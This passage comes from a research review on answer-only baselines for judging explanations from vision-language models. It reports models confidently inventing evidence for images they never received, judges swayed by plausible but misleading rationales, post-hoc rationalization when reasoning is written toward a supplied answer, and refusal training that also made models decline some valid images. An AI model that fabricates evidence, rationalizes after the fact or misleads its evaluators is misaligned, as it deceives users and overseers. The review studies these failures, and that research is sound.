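A few examples in the prompt should fix much of this, but they can also show the model what people say about a particular answer. On VQA-X, a researcher can avoid the second problem by choosing examples with other answers. That is harder on e-SNLI-VE, where a prompt that illustrates all three labels also shows the model the stock sentence for each. The prompt for the no-input version should therefore include the same explanations without their labels. If adding the labels raises the score, the gain comes from the answers, not the style.

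### Explanations without the image

Pitta and colleagues came closest to repeating Ambsdorf's experiment on a newer model. They asked Llama 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model from 2024, to label e-SNLI-VE examples and explain its choices, then replaced every photograph with a black image.

| Llama 3.2 Vision on e-SNLI-VE | Label accuracy | BERTScore of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with photograph | 44.5% | 0.866 |
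| Prompted, with black image | 36.0% | 0.871 |
| Fine-tuned, with photograph | 83.3% | 0.892 |

Removing the photograph made the model's labels worse but raised the BERTScore of its explanations very slightly. The model invented evidence to fit the hypothesis. For "2 basketball players", it wrote that the black image showed two people in basketball jerseys. The differences in score are small and come from single runs, so they are weak evidence about which explanations were better. They do show that the metric failed to penalise invented details, as happened with Ambsdorf's version without image features.

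The model always received the hypothesis and never received the correct label, so this was not an answer-only run. Copying words from the hypothesis could account for much of the score.

Newer models also describe images they haven't been given. Asadi and colleagues sent 200 questions about images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without attaching any images. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. For most models, this rose to between 90% and 100% when the prompt included an instruction to rely on the visual evidence.

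The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. GPT-5.1 answered fewer questions correctly on three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. An answer-only prompt that asks the model to guess may therefore produce a weaker baseline than one that simply asks for the explanation. It makes sense to try both prompts and report the stronger baseline.

Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays. It answered more test questions correctly than radiologists did, and Asadi and colleagues describe some of its explanations as indistinguishable from the reference ones. Like the larger models, it always had the question, so the experiment provides little evidence of what the answer alone reveals about the explanation.

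To clean the benchmarks, they removed every question that any of the models being compared could answer without the image. This left about a quarter of each benchmark and changed the models' ranking on two of the three benchmarks. A similar filter for explanations could keep only the examples where raters rejected the answer-only explanation. The remaining examples would depend on which baseline the researcher used, so scores from different filters would not be comparable.

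Some models may refuse to explain a photograph they can't see. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained ten models to do this, using correct images, blank images and images of the right kind but the wrong subject. The rate of ungrounded responses fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, depending on the model. The remaining failures involved images of the wrong subject, and the models also began to refuse some valid images. A refusal from such a model doesn't show that the explanation is hard to guess. The answer-only prompt could avoid this problem by asking what someone would probably say to justify "surfing", without mentioning a photograph.

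A language model can make up details in an explanation even when it is given the correct answer. In *NLKI* (2025), the text-only model Llama-3.1-8B received the question, the correct answer and descriptions of the image. It wrote good explanations when the descriptions covered what the question asked about, but made up details when they didn't. *NLKI* varied the descriptions, captions and retrieved facts, but none of the prompts it describes contains only the answer.

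### Models tested outside their training data

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Large and OLMo-7B to produce a label and an explanation together. They trained the models on either e-SNLI or e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations written by GPT-3, then tested them on 19 other datasets for textual entailment, fact-checking, and finding false statements in summaries.

In the human evaluation, 468 crowd workers rated 1,560 explanations from 13 of the models on three of the datasets. They rated only explanations of correct labels, using the same four-point scale as Kayser and colleagues, from "yes" to "no". T5-Large scored 0.679 out of 1 after training on 64 selected e-SNLI examples per label, and 0.678 after training on the full dataset. OLMo-7B scored 0.643 with 128 examples per label but 0.408 with the full dataset.

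A small training set may therefore be enough to teach a model to write explanations, which would make an answer-only baseline even easier to run. But all 13 models received both texts, so none was an answer-only baseline. Each of the 19 datasets also has only two or three labels, so the label could reveal at most 1.58 bits about an explanation.

An answer-only comparison would still have been informative. The 19 datasets have no human explanations, so Yang and colleagues looked for automatic scores that need no reference. The best, from a version of T5 trained to predict whether people would accept an explanation, had a rank correlation of 0.484 with the human ratings. Running this model on one stock sentence per label would show how high a generic reason scores.

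### Language models as judges

Models could rate far more explanations than people can, but a plausible explanation can mislead a model judge. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether answers to questions about images were correct. For each image, question and answer, they changed only the explanation.

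| What the judge saw with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |

The explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, without clearly improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Generic text made the judges slightly less willing to accept an answer, and an explanation taken from a different example made them much more likely to reject it. The increase in acceptance seems to depend on the explanation supporting the particular answer.

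An explanation written from the answer alone would usually do that. Cai and colleagues did not test one, and even their text-only writer had the question and an earlier explanation based on the image. If judges are too generous to both answer-only and full-input explanations, their ratings will understate the difference between them. Telling the judges to be conservative helped on average, but the change in how often they rejected wrong answers ranged from a gain of 22.7 percentage points to a loss of 1 point.

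More specific questions may work better. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges rated explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely separated explanations whose advice would work from the rest (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When asked whether following the advice would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67.

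In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, the researchers could tell which judge to trust because they could check the advice exactly. Exact checks are rarely possible for photographs, so researchers would need human ratings for a sample. They could also ask the judge a specific question, such as whether the photograph shows a net between two players, instead of asking whether the explanation is good. The paper did not test judges on answer-only explanations. All the explanations in its comparison were for denials, so the answer alone could not have indicated which reasons applied.

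People can be misled too. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that rationales from language models sway both human and model judgements of how plausible an answer is. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), Sieker, Junker and colleagues gave explanation models greyscale versions of images, including some from VQA-X, while 160 participants saw the originals in colour. One model explained a wrong answer about the season by writing that "the trees are green", although it had no colour information. Participants who saw explanations generally rated the systems as more competent, whether or not they had received colour images. Raters should therefore judge whether each detail is true rather than how capable the model seems.

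### Rationales written from a supplied answer

Developers often train models on worked solutions that another model wrote after seeing the correct answer. To test how this affects the training data, Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve 935 maths problems twice, once without the answers and once with each answer and a request for reasoning that reached it. They kept only solutions with the right final answer, then trained a copy of the model on each set of solutions.

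| Training solutions | MATH-500 accuracy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written without the answer | 95.1% | 71.7% |
| Written to reach a supplied answer | 78.9% | 44.4% |

The instruction lowered accuracy more than seeing the answer did. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it first, the drop in MATH-500 accuracy shrank from 16.2 points to 4.3, and with two more neutral prompts it was about 1 point. The worst solutions stated the answer near the beginning. Deleting the line that first stated it raised the accuracy of a model trained on those solutions from 64.2% to 88.8%.

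Annotators who write explanations for a known answer are in a similar position, so an explanation can be correct and still depend too much on its answer. However, Lee and colleagues always supplied the problem, so they did not measure what the answer reveals by itself. In maths, the answer probably reveals very little. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so each can carry almost 10 bits of information, but knowing that the answer is 204 hardly helps anyone guess the solution.

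Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a supplied answer shapes each step of the reasoning. At every token, they compared the model's uncertainty about the next one with and without the answer:

average of H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far)

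Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end slightly lowered the score for answer words in its reasoning, from 41.9 to 40.2, but this measure of dependence on the answer rose from 47.5 to 52.5. Counting words shared with the answer can therefore miss much of the answer's influence.

Peng and colleagues ran no answer-only comparison either, but removing the question from both terms would turn their measure into one:

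average of H(next token | text so far) − H(next token | answer, text so far)

For human explanations, it is safer to measure usable information, which is based on log loss, than to measure how much more certain the answer makes a model about each word. A model can be certain and wrong. Any open-weight model provides the probabilities needed to calculate usable information.
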